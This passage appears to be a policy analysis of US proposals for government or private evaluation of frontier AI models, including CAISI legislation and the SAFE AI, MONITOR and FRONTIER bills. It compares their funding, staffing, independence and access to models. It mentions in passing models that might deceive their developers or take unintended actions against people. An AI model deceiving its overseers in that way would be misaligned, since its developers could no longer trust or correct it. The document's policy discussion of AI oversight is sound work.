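METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. A 26-fold increase would bring that to about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The best horizon grew by roughly the same factor in the 20 months after March 2025, when it was about an hour, although METR has since moved to harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

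The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If that were twice as long, the horizon would grow fivefold over the same 17 months. A horizon 26 times as long also does not make a model 26 times as dangerous. It is weak evidence of whether the model can help with a biological weapon or deceive its developer, and a model that fails half the time is still unreliable for most work.

The sum is a better guide to how Commerce should write its first notice. If officials listed particular tests, models would probably have outgrown many of them before the laboratory opened. A request for an evaluator of cyber and biological dangers would still be accurate then, and rules on secrecy, conflicts of interest and access would also last longer than a list of tests.

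Commerce could also try to move faster. The three notices account for only about three of the 17 months, which leaves 14 for choosing an operator and negotiating with it. The Federation says the small version would prove its worth on an accelerated timeline, but it would have to go through the same legal steps. Staff would still have to be hired after the contract was signed. At Oak Ridge's 2014 pace of 110 days to fill a computing job, the first recruits would arrive after another doubling.

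### Putting CAISI into law

CAISI already exists, so strengthening it avoids most of this delay. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a basis in law, keep it inside NIST for now and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11, presumably including this one, had reached the House floor.

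The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient." According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

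Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer another explanation. House rules stop a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling, now $20 million, set by the Appropriations Committee. According to the two sources, this rule blocked the larger amounts before anyone formally introduced them. The accounts disagree about procedure, but either way the obstacle was not open opposition to a larger CAISI. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also supported more money.

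Twenty million dollars would cover a technical staff of 40 and leave $8 million for computing, offices and other employees. The technical staff would cost about $12 million, including five experts paid at AI company rates. But civil-service rules could prevent CAISI from paying those five experts that much.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, offered supporters of a larger center an answer to both problems. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, plus licensing fees from private auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says it would also let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the civil-service scale allows. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, which, according to Transformer, left it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass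 parts of it separately.

The committee's bill would do little about access or authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." The bill's supporters reasonably reply that a secure legal position would at least help CAISI recruit.

### The Energy Department as an alternative home

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, but an evaluator may have to recommend holding back a profitable product. The committee's bill calls only for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either into another Commerce office or into a separate agency within Commerce.

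Moving CAISI to the Energy Department would bring it closer to supercomputers and people with security clearances. An evaluator there could ask a weapons chemist at Livermore whether a model's instructions would work. But the department also runs the Genesis Mission, which depends on AI tools and credits from the companies CAISI would test, so the move might replace one conflict of interest with another. It would also put the center under a department that has taken months to approve conference trips.

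Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would leave CAISI unchanged and create a separate evaluation program in the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require testing for any developer whose systems exceed a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says some of the tests would be classified.

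The program would also have to help design the permanent oversight that would replace it. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for that oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The program would examine options up to and including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Congress Docket.

An expiry date lets Congress correct a poor design, which it has rarely done with the laboratories. It also makes hiring harder, because a researcher recruited in the fifth year would join a program with two years left. The plan would come from the secretary, so the evaluators' findings would have less protection than a weapons laboratory director's letter.

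The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. In September, Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) reported that senators did not expect any of three AI measures to advance, including a safety bill from Hawley.

### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Three newer proposals would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4 and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

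The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require people to oversee the work, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

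The AI safety legislation is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said they were asking experts to comment on the text.

Staffing the embedded teams looks manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts about five frontier laboratories. A team of six at each, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would require about 30 people. The government would need more people to run tests and judge results, but the organization would still be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute. The government would also have to keep the companies from hiring away the embedded evaluators.

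The delay is a more serious weakness. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The sponsors partly address this with an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary order a company to halt almost immediately after the bill passed, though at first the secretary would have to decide without the new evaluators' help.

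Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under the act, a company would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the government the same power over the company's records that reactor licenses provide. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement would formalize what the Trump administration is already doing.

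In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. A private verifier's independence depends on who chooses and pays it.

The FRONTIER Act also uses private verifiers but would not set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

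The July version shows how a finding could lead to a decision. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That would cover the largest company training runs of 2025, but not Switzerland's Apertus or AuroraGPT. The strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time.

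Suppose that a verifier decides in May that Model K poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning that it could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The process would then be:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can suspend or restrict Model K for 45 days on a preliminary judgment. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
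3. To keep the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding. The new order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Congress receives every order.

This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably have made the dispute over Anthropic's Fable more orderly, since someone would have had to write down the reasons and defend them.

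Developers below the top tier with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a redacted report of a yearly independent audit and send it to the attorney general and any state attorneys general who asked to take part. A commerce secretary could not easily suppress the report because other officials would already have it.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, which is the minimum under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A company in the strictest tier spends at least $9 million a day on AI development, so it could afford one such fine for a long time. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willfully ignoring one would be a crime.

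*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this version of the bill establishes the regulator in little more than a definition. The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, an under secretary for AI security, who would have 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing verifiers. That wait is much shorter than the SAFE AI Act's, but time horizons would still roughly triple during it at METR's rate.

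### Private verifiers or government testers

Supporters of private verifiers have a case against Congress simply paying CAISI to run the tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Several competing organizations may well invent better tests than one agency would, and they can pay their experts market rates.

The Institute for Security and Technology similarly observes that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation would require audits and evaluations before anyone has agreed on how to do them. But the Institute thinks that with so few frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessment. A private verifier with only five possible customers would depend on the income from each of them, which would make it harder to be impartial.

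The lack of tests is a good reason to pay for research, which a public laboratory could do as well as a private firm. But it doesn't settle who should choose the tester. The danger is that verifiers may not be independent of the AI industry, and the July FRONTIER bill would at least have GAO report on their independence every year.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would accept testing by either CAISI or private verifiers, as long as it is compulsory. It argues that both options need a properly funded CAISI, because somebody in government has to judge the verifiers.

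### X-Labs

The Institute for Progress is more interested in using AI for science than in testing companies' models. It proposes 25 independent research organizations, called X-Labs, each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, as much as the smallest X-Lab would get in a year. The program would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year, or about 1 percent of the combined science budgets of the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department.

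Some X-Labs would do open-ended basic research. Others would fill a particular gap, such as a missing dataset or tool, and others would give out small early grants. New teams could get $1 million to $3 million over two years to prepare. An X-Lab could plausibly develop tests for AI models as one such tool, but it would have no special access to closed models.

The agencies would not need a new law, because the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health can already use "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual rules for grants and contracts. The Institute describes the national laboratories as powerful but too bureaucratic and too narrow in their research. It wants X-Labs to have little reporting and small management teams. The national laboratories' contractors were also supposed to have plenty of freedom, and much of the paperwork was added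 later, after things went wrong.

No more than 70 percent of the X-Labs could renew for a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their funding. This directly addresses the risk that a laboratory will stay open after it stops being useful. But a fixed quota would also close good laboratories in a year when more than 70 percent deserved to renew. Staff would probably start looking for other jobs in the sixth year, when the experiments might be most productive.

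The Institute argues that seven years is still far better than what most scientists get. The standard biomedical grant pays one lead researcher about $600,000 a year for three to five years, often to employ students and postdocs who soon leave. An X-Lab could employ engineers and experienced scientists full time. The comparison is less favorable for an AI evaluator, because another body would have to take over its test records if it closed.

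### Who chooses the auditor

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each company. This is meant to keep auditors honest by separating them from the companies that pay for them. At present, companies either test their own models or choose who does.

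Garcia and Siegel Singh would prefer not to rely on an independent agency for the testing itself. They think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made such agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. Private auditors would be harder for a president to control. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, and an administration that could not change a report might still influence who was assigned to write it.

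Companies could easily afford the fees. If six companies paid $5 million each, the clearinghouse would have $30 million, three times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. But joining would be voluntary, and companies with something to hide would have the most reason to stay out. The government could discourage that by buying models only from companies that had joined.

The White House is trying a simpler plan that needs no standing public body. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed. It also reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

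The main advantage of this plan is speed. A company can hire an auditor within weeks, pay market rates and give it access the same day, without needing Congress to act. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can openly criticize a company even under terms the company set.

In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They want compulsory, independent audits. This plan leaves the government with little expertise of its own. If a company changes auditors after two years, the old auditor takes most of what it has learned with it, and no public laboratory has the earlier results.

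### The proposals side by side

The table uses "voluntary" where a company can refuse access. For the FRONTIER Act, it describes the July version.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Funding | Talent | Oversight burden | Independence | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory, small | Needs no new law | A few tens of millions of dollars a year | Dozens of staff, on contractor pay | Commerce approves the work | Outside operator, but Commerce can decline to order a test | Voluntary |
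| National AI Laboratory, full | Needs no new law | $130 million a year or more | Perhaps 700 staff, on contractor pay | The same, with more work to approve | Same as the small version | Voluntary |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Through committee | Up to $20 million a year | Civil servants and a capped number of experts | Federal hiring and spending rules | Harder to abolish, but still under the commerce secretary | Voluntary |
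| CAISI moved to Energy | Idea under discussion | Undecided | Weapons experts nearby | Likely to be heavy | New sponsor also promotes AI | Voluntary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not expected to move | Needs appropriations, ends after seven years | Could borrow laboratory experts | Likely to be heavy | Energy secretary reports to Congress | Compulsory above a threshold |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Needs appropriations | Needs skilled government evaluators | Federal rules | Commerce secretary decides | Evaluators inside companies |
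| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Regulator needs appropriations | Private verifiers | Federal rules for the regulator | Depends on who picks the verifier | Tied to approval for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Companies pay verifiers | Private verifiers | Verifiers need a license | Company picks its verifier | Unredacted records, at the largest companies |
| X-Labs | Could start without a new law | $10 million to $50 million each a year | Full-time scientists and engineers | Light | Strong until renewal | Voluntary |
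| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Company fees | Private auditors | Auditors need accreditation | Clearinghouse picks the auditor | Voluntary |
| White House auditors | Due by December 31 | Companies pay | Private auditors | Light | Company picks its auditor | Voluntary |

The proposals that could start soonest would have the weakest right of access to companies' models. Commerce could announce the National AI Laboratory immediately, but the laboratory would have to ask companies for access, as CAISI does. Its supporters can point out that companies gave UK AISI access voluntarily. But the public most needs companies to cooperate when a finding might delay a release, and they are less likely to do so then.

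Nearly all the plans for a government body give the final decision to a cabinet secretary, usually the commerce secretary. Their supporters could fairly argue that blocking a model is a political decision with large costs, so someone answerable to the president and the courts should make it. Whether the secretary should also control publication of the evaluator's finding is a separate question, because a secretary who can withhold the finding can overrule it without explaining why. The July FRONTIER bill handled this better than the plans to expand CAISI or sponsor a laboratory, because it sent the audits to people outside the department.

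Private verifiers can pay more than everyone else, and they might hire away CAISI's own staff. That could leave nobody in government able to judge the verifiers' work. The special pay authority in the Great American AI Act and the National AI Laboratory would each reduce that risk.

The Federation envisions its laboratory doing long-term research under CAISI's supervision, while a new foundation collects private donations for NIST. A similar division could work under the SAFE AI Act, with contractor staff running many of the tests and a federal official signing any order to stop a model. The bill delays the companies' duties by 18 months, about as long as NIST took to set up its cybersecurity center. If Commerce published its first notice on the day the bill became law, the laboratory could therefore have an operator by the time those duties began.
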